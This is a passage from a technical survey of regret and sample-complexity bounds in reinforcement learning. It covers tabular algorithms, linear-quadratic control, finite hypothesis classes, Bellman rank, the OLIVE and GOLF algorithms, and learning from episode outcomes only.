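In the hard example, the learner starts in a waiting state and chooses when to leave. It then walks down a tree to one of many end states, where it takes one more action. That action leads to either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 in each remaining period in which rewards are available, or a bad state, which gives none. The two are equally likely, except that one combination of departure time, end state and action makes the good state slightly more likely. There are about HSA combinations, and reaching the good state yields a total reward of about H. The worst-case regret for a bandit with k actions and rewards between 0 and 1 is at least of order √(kN), so the regret here is at least of order $H\sqrt{HSAN}$, which is the bound above.

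Without noise, trying each combination once would be enough. If the transition probabilities are the same in every period, the departure time cannot matter in this way, so only about SA combinations remain and the lower bound becomes $\sqrt{H^2SAN}$.

### Matching the lower bound

In *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) came close to the lower bound with an algorithm called UCBVI. It estimates the transition probabilities from past visits, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each entry, and solves the Bellman equation backward with these optimistic numbers. They reduced the regret's dependence on the number of states from S to √S by directly bounding the error in the expected value of the next state, rather than the error in the whole list of transition probabilities.

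They also made the bonus depend on V, the variance of the next state's value. After n visits, the error in an entry is of order √(V/n). Summing over all periods of all episodes and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum\sqrt{V/n}\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum 1/n}\;\sqrt{\sum V}.$$

Each entry contributes 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … to the first sum on the right, which is therefore at most about SAH log N. In the second sum, the variances of successive periods add up to roughly the variance of the episode's total reward, which is at most H² because the total lies between 0 and H. The second sum is therefore at most about NH², whereas bounding V by H² in each period separately would give NH³. The right side is then at most about $\sqrt{H^3SAN}$ up to logarithms, which matches the lower bound.

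UCBVI's regret bound has a further term of order S²AH³, which grows with N only through logarithmic factors. This term dominates the bound until N reaches about S³AH³, a period called the burn-in. In the example with 100 states, ten actions and 20 periods, the burn-in lasts about 80 billion episodes.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, removed the burn-in. Up to logarithms, their regret bound is

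$$\min\big\{\sqrt{H^3SAN},\;HN\big\}$$

for every N. The second quantity is what a learner loses if it earns nothing at all, and it is the smaller one until N reaches SAH, or 20,000 episodes in the example.

Earlier proofs worked only when the amount of data far exceeded S², because a model of the transitions has about S² numbers for each action and period. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm updates its estimate for an entry only when the number of visits to it reaches a power of two, and it uses only the most recent half of the data. Each estimate therefore changes at most about log N times. This limits the number of ways the estimates and the learner's choices can depend on each other, so the proof needs only an amount of data proportional to S.

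The remaining gap was logarithmic. A standard bonus includes a factor of about log N so that, with high probability, every estimate stays above the true value in every episode. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, use a bonus whose logarithm shrinks as visits accumulate. Some estimates then fall below the true values, so the learner is no longer strictly optimistic, and much of the proof bounds how far these shortfalls spread from one period to the one before. The expected regret matches the lower bound up to a constant when N is large. However, the result again has a burn-in, and Zamir and colleagues leave open the problem of removing it.

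| Result | Order of regret | When it reaches the √N rate |
|---|---|---|
| Azar, Osband and Munos | √(H³SAN) + S²AH³, up to logarithms | N above about S³AH³ |
| Zhang and colleagues | min{√(H³SAN), HN}, up to logarithms | N above about SAH |
| Zamir and colleagues | √(H³SAN) + H³S²A(log N)² | N above about S³AH³, times logarithms |
| Lower bound | min{√(H³SAN), HN} | N above about SAH |

Zhang and colleagues' result implies that learning a policy within ε of optimal takes about SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the running example, that is eight million episodes for ε = 1, which is 5% of the largest possible reward, and 800 million for ε = 0.1. The deterministic version of the problem takes at most 20,000 suboptimal episodes to solve exactly. Random access to a simulator does not reduce the order of the sample count in the noisy problem, so most of the episodes in the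 tabular case are needed for estimation rather than for reaching states.

The bounds for noisy systems shrink when there is little noise. Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound of order $\sqrt{SAHN\,v}+SAH^2$, up to logarithms, where v measures the variance in the system. In a deterministic system v is 0, so the bound reduces to order SAH². OCP's guarantee has the same order, since it allows SAH suboptimal episodes that each lose at most H. For systems with the same rules in every period, Zhou, Zhang and Du give a single algorithm that achieves both the deterministic rate SA and the noisy rate √(SAN), up to logarithms, without requiring the kind of system as an input.

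When the rules do not change and the total reward is at most 1, the regret bound need not depend on the horizon. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of order √(SAN) + S⁸A³, up to logarithms in S, A and N. With ten states and two actions, the second term dominates until about 3 × 10¹⁶ episodes. An earlier bound, √(SAN log H) + S²A log H, is smaller for any ordinary horizon. The newer result mainly settles the theoretical question of whether very long episodes are inherently harder.

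Q-learning is as good as OCP in a deterministic table, but it has not yet matched the best algorithms under noise. It stores only SAH numbers (20,000 in the example), while an algorithm that estimates all the transition probabilities stores about S²AH (two million). Of the Q-learning variants that Zhang and colleagues compare, the one with the shortest burn-in reaches the optimal rate only when N exceeds about SAH⁵. Chen and colleagues call it an open question whether any method that uses so little memory can be optimal for every amount of data.

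### Polytopes: equalities and inequalities

If prior knowledge about Q* takes the form of linear equalities and inequalities, the tables that satisfy them form a polytope whose eluder dimension equals its geometric dimension.

If three unknown values each lie between 0 and 1, the possible triples fill a cube, which has dimension 3, and any two of the values give no information about the third. If the learner also knows that the values sum to 1, only a flat triangular slice of the cube remains. Any two values now determine the third, so the dimension is 2. Each further equality that does not follow from the others removes another dimension. The class with shared values in the earlier two-action example is also a slice of this kind, where two equalities reduce the dimension from 4 to 2.

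Inequalities lower the dimension only if they combine to force an equality. If all three values are known to lie between 0.49 and 0.51, the cube is tiny but still has dimension 3. OCP's guarantee is the same for the tiny cube as for the large one, although an episode in the tiny cube can lose very little reward.

Inequalities can determine the best action without changing the eluder dimension. Suppose there is one period with 100 actions, and the learner knows that a higher-numbered action is never worse than a lower-numbered one. Action 100 must then be optimal. But OCP computes the highest possible value of each action separately, and at the start this is 1 for all of them. If it breaks ties in favour of low numbers and only action 100 gives a reward, it tries the other 99 first. The eluder dimension is 100, so the bound is nearly exact for OCP, but a learner that compared actions within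 each candidate table would make no mistakes.

### What inequalities and advice can save

Inequalities can limit how much an episode loses, a benefit the dimension does not capture. If prior knowledge confines every entry to an interval of width w, the action OCP chooses in any period is within w of the best one, so the whole episode loses at most Hw, however many entries are still unknown.

Upper limits on individual entries can also remove the need to explore. Suppose the learner knows an upper limit for each entry. OCP never values the best action below its true value, so it never takes an action whose limit is below that value. Since the proof of OCP's theorem involves only entries that the learner visits, the number of suboptimal episodes is at most the number of entries whose limit is at least the optimal value of their state. On the 50-state chain, the learner never fails if it knows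 that moving left is worth at most ½ in each of the 49 states along the direct route to the reward, and that no other value exceeds 1, even though the eluder dimension is still 5,000. Lower limits on separate entries do not help OCP, because it acts only on upper values.

This calculation relies on the limits being correct. A wrong limit may exclude Q* from the class, and the guarantee is then lost. Golowich and Moitra (2022), in *Can Q-Learning Be Improved with Advice?*, study noisy tables in which the learner receives a prediction of Q* that may be wrong. If, roughly, the prediction does not undervalue some good action in every state, they can replace the full set of state-action pairs in the regret bound with the pairs for which the prediction is grossly inaccurate. When this condition fails, their algorithm still has sublinear regret, so its average loss per episode goes to zero.

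The condition treats overestimates and underestimates differently because an optimistic learner soon tries an action it overvalues and corrects the estimate, but it may never try an action it undervalues.

### Linear systems with quadratic cost

Engineers often describe a physical system by a list of n state variables, such as positions and speeds, and a list of m inputs, such as forces. In a linear system, the next state is

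$$x'=Fx+Ga$$

for fixed matrices F and G, where x is the state and a the input. The learner pays a cost in each period that is quadratic in x and a, so that large deviations and large inputs are expensive. Linear-quadratic control is the problem of minimizing the total cost.

Control theory shows that the lowest achievable future cost is also quadratic. If z is the vector that lists the n state variables and then the m inputs, that cost is

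$$z^\top M_t z$$

for some symmetric matrix $M_t$. Wen and Van Roy take the quadratics to be positive semidefinite, meaning that they are never negative. This fits a cost, and Q*, as a total reward, is its negative.

The matrix has m + n rows and columns. It has m + n entries on the diagonal and (m + n)(m + n − 1)/2 above it, and symmetry determines those below. Adding the two numbers and multiplying by the H periods gives

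$$\dim_E=\frac{(m+n)(m+n+1)}{2}\,H.$$

No smaller number would do, because each measurement can reveal a matrix entry that the previous ones left undetermined. Setting one variable to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a diagonal entry. Setting two variables to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the sum of their diagonal entries plus twice the entry that links them. Requiring costs to be nonnegative only imposes inequalities on the matrix entries, so, as with polytopes, it does not lower the dimension.

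A cart that balances a pole has four state variables (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed) and one input. Near the upright position, the system is approximately linear. With n = 4, m = 1 and H = 20, the quadratic class has 15 parameters per period, or 300 in total, so OCP acts suboptimally in at most 300 episodes. A table that divides each of the five variables into ten cells has 10⁵ entries per period, or two million in total, and it only approximates Q*. With three more state variables, the quadratic class has 720 parameters and the table has two billion entries.

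The bound of 300 is conditional because OCP, as Wen and Van Roy define it, needs an action that maximizes the optimistic value. Such an action always exists when the number of actions is finite, but with continuous inputs the optimistic value might approach a limit without reaching it. Wen and Van Roy say the algorithm is easy to modify for such cases, but they do not present the modified version.

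A more practical problem is that the theorem limits the number of bad episodes but not how bad they are. Converting this limit to a regret bound requires bounded rewards, and a quadratic cost has no upper limit. A learner that experiments with large forces could incur enormous costs in those 300 episodes, so Wen and Van Roy give no regret bound for this class.

The bound is also far from the best possible when the system's rules are the same in every period. Each observed transition gives the whole next state, so transitions from five linearly independent combinations of state and input determine F and G exactly. Fifteen sufficiently varied observations of the cost determine the cost function. A single 20-period episode can supply all these observations if the inputs are varied enough. As with the table, a class of Q-functions with separate parameters for each period does not exploit the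 rules staying the same.

### Random costs and random disturbances

If the dynamics are deterministic but rewards and starting states are random, OCP no longer works. Wu and colleagues have an efficient algorithm for a wider class that includes linear-quadratic control. It adds random noise to its fitted values to encourage exploration. Noise in all directions could grow exponentially over the periods, so the algorithm adds it only in directions the data have not covered. Deterministic transitions let the learner avoid this growth on any path within the covered directions, and a path can leave those directions only a limited number of times.

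With rewards between 0 and 1 per period, their regret is of order

$$d^{5/2}H^{5/2}+d^2H^{3/2}\sqrt N$$

up to logarithms. The number of features d is 15 for the cart, one for each free entry in the matrix. With H = 20 and constants omitted, this bound falls below the trivial bound HN only after more than a million episodes. That compares one upper bound with another, so it does not prove that random rewards make the problem thousands of times harder, but no similarly small guarantee is available here once the rewards are noisy.

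When random disturbances also affect the state, theorists usually study one long run of T periods instead of repeated episodes. *Regret Bounds for the Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári, 2011) applies optimism to this problem and obtains regret of order √T. Wen and Van Roy point out that the constants in that analysis grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and say they knew of no efficient way to run the algorithm. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for High Dimensional Linear Quadratic Systems* (Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2012) avoids the exponential growth for sparse systems, in which each variable depends directly on only a few others, but needs further technical assumptions.

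Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration Is Optimal for Online LQR*, then showed that sparsity and optimism are both unnecessary. Their learner repeatedly estimates F and G from its data, computes the controller that would be optimal if the estimates were correct, and adds a small random disturbance to each input. Its regret is of order

$$\sqrt{m^2nT}$$

up to logarithms, and they prove a lower bound of the same order. The dependence on the number of variables is therefore polynomial, and no other method can improve on the rate.

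### Why random inputs work here

A fixed linear controller chooses a = Kx for some matrix K, so the next state is (F + GK)x plus noise. Many different pairs of F and G give the same F + GK and would therefore produce the same data. To separate the two matrices, the learner has to disturb the input, which it can do by adding random changes.

A rough calculation shows why the price is √T. If the disturbance has variance σ², it adds a cost proportional to σ² in each period, or σ²T in total. After T periods, the squared error in the estimated matrices is about 1/(σ²T). Near the optimal controller, the extra cost per period is proportional to the squared error, because the cost function is smooth and flat at its minimum. Over T periods, estimation error therefore costs about 1/σ². The total is

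$$\sigma^2T+\frac{1}{\sigma^2},$$

which is smallest when σ² = 1/√T, where both terms equal √T. For a million periods, this means a disturbance with a standard deviation of about 0.03 in suitable units.

Random actions fail on the chain because a partly correct sequence of moves gives no information about the reward. In a linear system, every period gives information about the same two matrices, so what the learner finds out near the target also applies far from it, and it doesn't need to visit remote states. Small deviations also add little to the quadratic cost, whereas one wrong move on the chain forfeits the whole reward.

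This depends on the system staying under control while the learner experiments. In an unstable system, a poor controller can let the state and the costs grow exponentially. Simchowitz and Foster therefore assume that the learner starts with a controller that may be far from optimal but keeps the system stable.

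## Finite hypothesis classes

A finite hypothesis class is a list of candidates for Q*, whereas tables, polytopes and quadratics describe Q* by a set of unknown numbers. For example, an engineer might have 1,024 versions of a simulator, compute the optimal Q-function of each, and know that one version matches the real system. In a deterministic system, the number of candidates bounds the number of suboptimal episodes, but this bound is often very loose.

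### One candidate per failure

In a deterministic system, a simple learner acts suboptimally in at most $|\mathcal{Q}|-1$ episodes, where $|\mathcal{Q}|$ is the number of candidates. At the start of each episode, it picks the remaining candidate that predicts the highest total reward from the starting state and takes that candidate's highest-valued actions until the episode ends. If the reward equals the prediction, the episode was optimal, because Q* is still among the candidates and the chosen candidate predicted at least as much as Q*, which predicts the best attainable reward. If the reward differs from the prediction, the learner eliminates the candidate. It never eliminates Q*, because following Q* always yields the reward Q* predicts. Every suboptimal episode therefore eliminates one of the $|\mathcal{Q}|-1$ wrong candidates.

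Wen and Van Roy get the same limit for OCP by bounding the eluder dimension. If each triple in a sequence is independent of those before it, then at each triple at least two candidates disagree after agreeing on all the earlier ones. Each triple therefore splits at least one group of candidates that had agreed so far. The candidates start in one group and can end in at most $|\mathcal{Q}|$ groups, so the sequence has at most $|\mathcal{Q}|-1$ triples.

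Supervised learning is much cheaper. Suppose a learner receives random examples with correct labels. A candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases survives n examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so

$$n=\frac{\ln(|\mathcal{Q}|/p)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples eliminate all such candidates with probability at least 1 − p. With ε = 10% and p = 5%, a list of 1,024 candidates takes 100 examples and a list of a million takes 169.

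This argument requires the examples to come from the same distribution as the cases the learner will later face. In reinforcement learning, the data depend on the learner's policy. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) gives this as the reason why a small $\log|\mathcal{Q}|$ does not make a problem easy. A candidate can be right almost everywhere and still miss the only reward, as with the indicator functions discussed earlier.

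### Three classes of 1,024 functions

Even when nothing is random, the number of functions is a poor measure of difficulty. The table compares three classes of 1,024 functions each, on problems with one period and one starting state. The last two columns give the largest number of suboptimal episodes for the learner that crosses off one candidate at a time and for OCP.

| Class | Eluder dimension | One at a time | OCP |
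|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 different constants | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Every assignment of 0 or 1 to ten actions | 10 | 1,022 | 9 |
| Functions equal to 1 at one of 1,024 actions and 0 at the rest | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,023 |

A single reward identifies a constant. The learner doesn't even need that reward, since a constant Q* makes all actions equally good.

Knowing the values of any nine of the ten actions doesn't determine the tenth, so the dimension is 10. If only action 10 gives a reward and ties go to the lowest-numbered action, OCP tries actions 1 to 9 once each, and every failure removes half of the remaining functions. The simpler learner can take action 1 in 512 separate episodes, because 512 candidate functions give it the value 1, and it can go 1,022 episodes in all without a reward.

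The last class consists of the indicator functions from the section on the eluder dimension, and no other method does better on it. If the rewarded action is chosen at random, a learner spends an average of 511.5 episodes on unrewarded actions, whatever order it tries them in.

### When optimism is the wrong principle

The last class becomes easy if we add the signpost described earlier, an extra action whose small payoff reveals which action is the good one. A learner needs to pull the signpost only once to find the good action, but OCP never pulls it.

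*Crush Optimism with Pessimism* (2020) describes a version for noisy rewards, called the "cheating code". It adds actions whose small rewards encode the number of the best action in binary. For 1,024 actions the code has ten digits, so without noise ten pulls would identify the best action, which is exactly $\log_2|\mathcal{Q}|$. With noise the learner has to repeat each pull, but it still has to study only ten actions instead of 1,024.

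Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, propose a measure that takes such information into account, the decision-estimation coefficient. Their candidates are complete models of the environment, which give the probability of everything the learner might observe. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the class of models and $\bar e$ the learner's current guess. Let $V_e(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy π under model e, and $V_e^\star$ the best attainable. For a number γ > 0, the coefficient is

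$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal{E},\bar e)=\min_{p}\,\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\Big[V_e^\star-V_e(\pi)-\gamma\,D^2\big(e(\pi),\bar e(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

The learner chooses p, a probability distribution over policies, and an opponent then chooses the worst model for the learner. $D^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the two models' predictions of what the learner will observe. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if no observation is possible under both. The coefficient is small if the learner can guarantee that an episode either loses little reward or provides evidence against its guess. γ sets the weight of that evidence relative to lost reward.

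For the 1,024 actions, take as the guess a world in which nothing pays, which fits everything the learner sees until its first success. Without the signpost, its best choice is to pick an action uniformly. It then has a chance of 1/1,024 of hitting the good action, and only a hit produces evidence. The coefficient is

$$1-\frac{1+2\gamma}{1024},$$

which reaches zero only at γ = 511.5, the average number of wasted episodes. With the signpost, the learner can take that action every time. It loses less than 1 and always gets evidence worth 2γ, so the coefficient is below zero once γ reaches ½.

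Foster and colleagues use the coefficient to bound regret from both sides. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, and with a version of the coefficient that considers only models close to the guess,

$$\max_{\gamma}\min\{N\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma,\;\gamma\}\;\lesssim\;\text{Regret}(N)\;\lesssim\;\min_{\gamma}\max\{N\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma,\;\gamma\log|\mathcal{E}|\}.$$

For A unrelated noisy actions, the coefficient is about A/γ, and the lower bound gives the familiar √(AN). Estimation-to-Decisions, the algorithm that achieves the upper bound, fits a model to the data after each episode, solves the minimization with that model as the guess, and draws a policy from the solution. Foster and Rakhlin contrast this with supervised learning, where one algorithm suits every class, to a first approximation.

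The upper bound again includes a logarithmic term, which comes from estimation, but the term depends on the number of models rather than the number of Q-functions. Many environments share the same Q*, so a small class of Q-functions can correspond to a very large class of models. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their upper bounds are generally tight only for learners that model the environment's rules. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) narrows other gaps between the upper and lower bounds but leaves this one open.

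Later work replaced $\log|\mathcal{E}|$ with the logarithm of the number of value functions, at first by reintroducing optimism. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) does this without optimism. Its coefficient exceeds the optimistic one by at most a small additive term and can be much smaller.

They demonstrate this with two models and three actions. One of the first two actions gives a reward of 1 with probability slightly above ½ and the other with probability slightly below ½, and the models differ in which action is better. The third action has the same tiny average reward under both models, but the reward is constant under one and varies under the other, so taking this action once identifies the correct model. The optimistic method compares only average rewards, so it never takes the third action and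 has regret of order √N. The method of Liu and colleagues takes the third action in the first round and has regret of at most 1, however long it runs.

### A short list that takes exponentially many episodes

Signposts are a special kind of luck. In their absence, a realizable class with a small $\log|\mathcal{Q}|$ can take a number of episodes exponential in H. Jiang and colleagues restate an example by Krishnamurthy and others in which the environment is a tree. Each of H actions chooses one of A branches, so there are $A^H$ leaves. Every leaf pays 1 with probability ½, except for one that pays 1 with probability ½ + ε. The hypothesis class contains one function for each possible position of the better leaf, so it is realizable and $\log|\mathcal{Q}|$ is only H log A. But the class gives no hint about where the better leaf is, and the learner faces a bandit with $A^H$ unrelated actions.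 To find a policy better than the rest with probability above ⅔, any algorithm needs at least about

$$\frac{A^H}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. With two actions and ten periods, the list again has 1,024 entries. With 50 periods it has about 10¹⁵.

The transitions in this example are deterministic, and the noise in the rewards accounts only for the factor 1/ε². If the good leaf always gave a reward of 1 and the others 0, OCP could still run 1,023 episodes on the ten-period tree without reaching the good leaf. Assuming completeness would not help either, because the class is already complete. No reward arrives before the last period, so backing up a candidate's values for the next period gives the same candidate's values for the current one. In the last period, the backup is the true reward function, which one of the candidates matches.

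In the tree, data from one policy gives no information about the final reward of a policy that ends at a different leaf. A guarantee in terms of $\log|\mathcal{Q}|$ needs an environment in which data from a few policies can test the predictions of all the others.

### Bellman rank

Jiang and colleagues make this requirement precise. Take two candidates f and g and a period t. Let the learner follow g's preferred actions until period t, and from there let f choose. The average Bellman error of f is the expected value of

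$$f_t(x_t,a_t)-r_t-\max_{a'}f_{t+1}(x_{t+1},a').$$

When f = Q*, this average is zero for every g. The averages for period t form a square matrix with a row for each f and a column for each g. With 1,024 candidates, the matrix has about a million entries. The Bellman rank, b, is the largest rank among the H matrices, one per period. If b is small, each entry is the inner product of two short vectors of length b, one that depends only on f and one only on g.

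The rank is at most S in an environment with S states, however many candidates there are. This is because the average error of f is a sum over states, and each term multiplies the probability that g leads to the state, which does not depend on f, by the error f makes there, which does not depend on g. But the tree has $A^{H-1}$ states in the last period, and the rank is about as large (512 with two actions and ten periods).

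The Bellman rank can also be small in environments with far too many states for a table. Suppose a robot moves through a grid of 50 squares and sees only camera images. The number of possible images is huge, but if the candidates depend only on the current image, the rank is at most 50, because the distribution of images depends only on the square. For linear control with n state variables and candidates that are quadratic in the state, the rank is at most n² + 1, which is 17 for the cart with the pole.

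### OLIVE, step by step

OCP deletes a function because of its value at a single triple, which one visit cannot check when transitions are random. OLIVE (Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination), the algorithm of Jiang and colleagues, tests averages instead:

1. Among the remaining candidates, it picks the one that predicts the highest reward at the start, and runs that candidate's policy for a batch of episodes.
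2. It estimates the candidate's average Bellman error in each period. By the identity in the introduction, the errors add up to the gap between predicted and actual reward. If the sum is small, the policy is close to optimal, and OLIVE stops.
3. Otherwise, it finds a period t with a large error. It runs the same policy for a second batch but takes a random action in period t.
4. From this batch it estimates the error in period t of every remaining candidate, using the episodes in which the random action happened to be the one that candidate prefers.
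5. It deletes every candidate whose error is clearly different from zero, and starts again.

The rank limits the number of rounds. Without sampling error, each candidate that survives the rounds that delete candidates for their errors in period t has zero error in that period under every policy used in those rounds, so its vector is orthogonal to those policies' vectors. If the next optimistic candidate has a nonzero error in period t under its own policy, that policy's vector must be linearly independent of the earlier ones. This can happen at most b times per period, which limits OLIVE to about bH rounds. With sampling error, each round shrinks the volume of possible vectors by at least a fixed factor, and the bound on the number of rounds grows only by a logarithmic factor.

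Within a round, one batch tests all the candidates at once. The batch has to be large enough that none of the estimates is far off, and this takes a number of episodes proportional to $\log|\mathcal{Q}|$, as in supervised learning. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, OLIVE finds a policy within ε of optimal after

$$\frac{b^2H^3A\log|\mathcal{Q}|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, up to constants and other logarithms. Completeness is not necessary.

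This bound is useful only when there are many candidates. A learner could also run every candidate's policy separately and keep the best, which takes about $|\mathcal{Q}|\log|\mathcal{Q}|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With b = 20, H = 10 and A = 2, OLIVE has the smaller bound only if there are more than 800,000 candidates. With 10¹⁰⁰ candidates and ε = 0.1, OLIVE's bound is about 2 × 10¹⁰ episodes, while testing the policies one by one would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ episodes.

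OLIVE also has to go through every hypothesis in the class, which limits it to small problems in practice. Jiang and colleagues describe this as its biggest drawback. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) cites a proof that OLIVE's optimistic step is NP-hard in the worst case.

### The Bellman eluder dimension

Some problems have a small eluder dimension but a large Bellman rank, and others have the reverse. Jin and colleagues combine the two ideas by applying the eluder dimension to Bellman residuals instead of Q-functions, and to probability distributions instead of single points.

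The residual of a candidate f in period t is the function $f_t$ minus the Bellman backup of $f_{t+1}$. Call a distribution μ over states and actions ε-independent of $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ if some candidate's residual g satisfies

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_i}[g]\big)^2}\le\varepsilon\quad\text{but}\quad\big|\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[g]\big|>\varepsilon.$$

This means that the candidate looks consistent on average under all the earlier distributions but inconsistent under the new one. The Bellman eluder dimension, $\dim_{BE}$, is the length of the longest sequence in any period in which every distribution is independent of its predecessors at one common scale of at least ε. The distributions can be either those that the candidates' own policies generate or those concentrated on a single state and action, and Jin and colleagues use whichever gives the smaller dimension.

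A Bellman rank of b implies a Bellman eluder dimension of at most about b log(1/ε), if the definition of the rank also lets g choose the action in period t. If the class is complete, the Bellman eluder dimension is also at most the ordinary eluder dimension, because each Bellman residual is then the difference between two members of the class. Jin and colleagues also construct problems in which the Bellman eluder dimension is at most 5 but the Bellman rank and the ordinary eluder dimension are both arbitrarily large.

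### GOLF, and what completeness buys

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, GOLF (Global Optimism based on Local Fitting), starts each episode by picking the remaining candidate with the highest predicted reward, then follows that candidate's policy. After every episode, it checks each candidate $f$ against all the transitions observed so far. For each period, it computes $f_t$'s squared error in predicting the target $r_t+\max_{a'}f_{t+1}(x_{t+1},a')$. It keeps $f$ if, in every period, this error is within a fixed tolerance of the smallest error that any function in the class achieves on the same targets.

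GOLF compares f's squared error with that of the best fit to the same targets because squared error alone can favor a wrong candidate. Suppose an action gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1, so its true value is ½. The correct candidate predicts ½ for the action, but its targets are 0 and 1, so its average squared error is 0.25. A wrong candidate that assigns 0.4 to both later states and 0.6 to the action has an error of only 0.04, because its targets do not vary. The best possible fit to the correct candidate's targets also has an error of 0.25, so the correct candidate's excess error is zero. A prediction of 0.4 would fit the wrong candidate's targets perfectly, so the wrong candidate's excess error is 0.04.

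The comparison works only if the class contains that best fit, which is the Bellman backup of the candidate's later values. GOLF therefore needs either a complete class or a larger auxiliary class that contains all the backups. OLIVE avoids the problem by averaging signed errors, so that the randomness cancels. In the example, the correct candidate's average error is 0 and the wrong one's is 0.2. But genuine errors of opposite sign in different states also cancel, so each batch gives less information.

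Completeness improves the bound considerably. With total rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite class that is complete, GOLF's regret is of order

$$H\sqrt{\dim_{BE}\,N\log|\mathcal{Q}|}$$

up to logarithms. Jin and colleagues also reanalyse OLIVE in terms of their dimension, in a version that takes no random actions and so avoids the factor A.

| Algorithm | Setting | Assumptions on the class | Episodes |
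|---|---|---|---|
| OCP | Deterministic | Realizable | At most $\dim_E[\mathcal{Q}]\le\lvert\mathcal{Q}\rvert-1$ suboptimal |
| OLIVE | Noisy | Realizable | $H^3\dim_{BE}^2\log\lvert\mathcal{Q}\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |
| GOLF | Noisy | Realizable and complete | $H^2\dim_{BE}\log\lvert\mathcal{Q}\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |

For a dimension of 20 and a horizon of 10, GOLF's bound is 200 times smaller than OLIVE's. It also improves on the earlier bound in *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*, where regret grows in proportion to the eluder dimension rather than its square root. Like OLIVE, GOLF has no efficient implementation for general classes. OLIVE's guarantee covers only the dimension based on the candidates' own policies, so GOLF applies to some problems outside OLIVE's analysis.

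Methods based on the decision-estimation coefficient have since caught up. For problems with a small Bellman eluder dimension of this kind, Liu and colleagues improve the regret of the previous model-free version from order $N^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{N}$ with completeness, and from $N^{3/4}$ to $N^{2/3}$ without it. Their method does not rely on optimism, so it also extends to some environments in which an adversary changes the rewards from episode to episode.

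### Learning from the total reward alone

All these algorithms for noisy systems use the reward from each period, but in some applications the learner sees only the outcome of the whole episode. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) mentions clinical trials, where the result appears after a full course of treatment, and the training of language models on judgements of complete answers.

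Observing only the total reward causes difficulties when there is noise, but in a deterministic system with noiseless rewards, the limit of $|\mathcal{Q}|-1$ suboptimal episodes still holds. The learner that crosses off one candidate at a time compares only the total reward with the prediction, so it does not need the separate rewards.

Chen and colleagues measure the difficulty of an environment by its coverability C. This is the smallest number for which one fixed distribution per period covers every candidate's policy, in the sense that no policy visits any state and action more than C times as often as the distribution does. For a table C is at most SA, since the uniform distribution will do, and for the tree it is $A^H$. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of optimal after about

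$$\frac{C H^3\log|\mathcal{Q}|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. This is only a factor of H more than GOLF needs when it sees every reward. The learner must also have a realizable class of reward functions and a class that contains all the backups, and the logarithm covers the largest of the classes.

The algorithm looks for a Q-function and a reward function that together predict a high reward, satisfy the Bellman equation and fit the observed totals. To find out how much each period contributed, it runs H episodes per round and switches to a fixed reference policy after a different period in each. It must choose the two functions together. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a learner that first fits the rewards and then explores optimistically may never find a good policy.

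If the transitions are deterministic, most of this machinery is unnecessary. The Bellman equation then holds exactly on every path, not just on average, so

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\Big[Q^\star_t(x_t,a_t)-\max_{a'}Q^\star_{t+1}(x_{t+1},a')\Big]$$

is the expected total reward of the path. Each candidate for Q* therefore makes its own prediction of the total, and the learner can compare the predictions with the outcomes by ordinary squared error. Random next states, which made the wrong candidate look better in the GOLF example, no longer distort the comparison. Realizability of the Q-functions is enough, with no completeness and no separate class of reward functions, and the learner runs one episode per round. The bound is of order $CH^4\log|\mathcal{Q}|/\varepsilon^2$, where C is now an average over starting states.

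Noisy outcomes still increase the number of episodes needed. For learning from recorded episodes, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a lower bound using a system whose only state is the time. Each period offers two actions, worth (1 + Δ)/2 and (1 − Δ)/2. The learner sees one label per episode, either 0 or H, whose average equals the total worth of the actions taken. One wrong action changes that average by Δ, while a single label is typically off by about H/2. Detecting the mistake by comparing two plans takes on the order of H²/Δ² episodes.

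The loss can be much greater when the environment has many actions and the learner relies on the form of the reward function. Chen and colleagues construct a problem with two periods and known transitions, in which each reward is an increasing function of a weighted sum of d features. A learner that sees both rewards needs about d²/ε² episodes, but one that sees only their sum needs exponentially many in d to come within 0.1 of optimal, because the sum behaves like the rectified linear units discussed earlier, which are flat outside a small region. The coverability bound still holds, since C is itself exponentially large in this problem.

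## Linear features when only the optimal value function is linear

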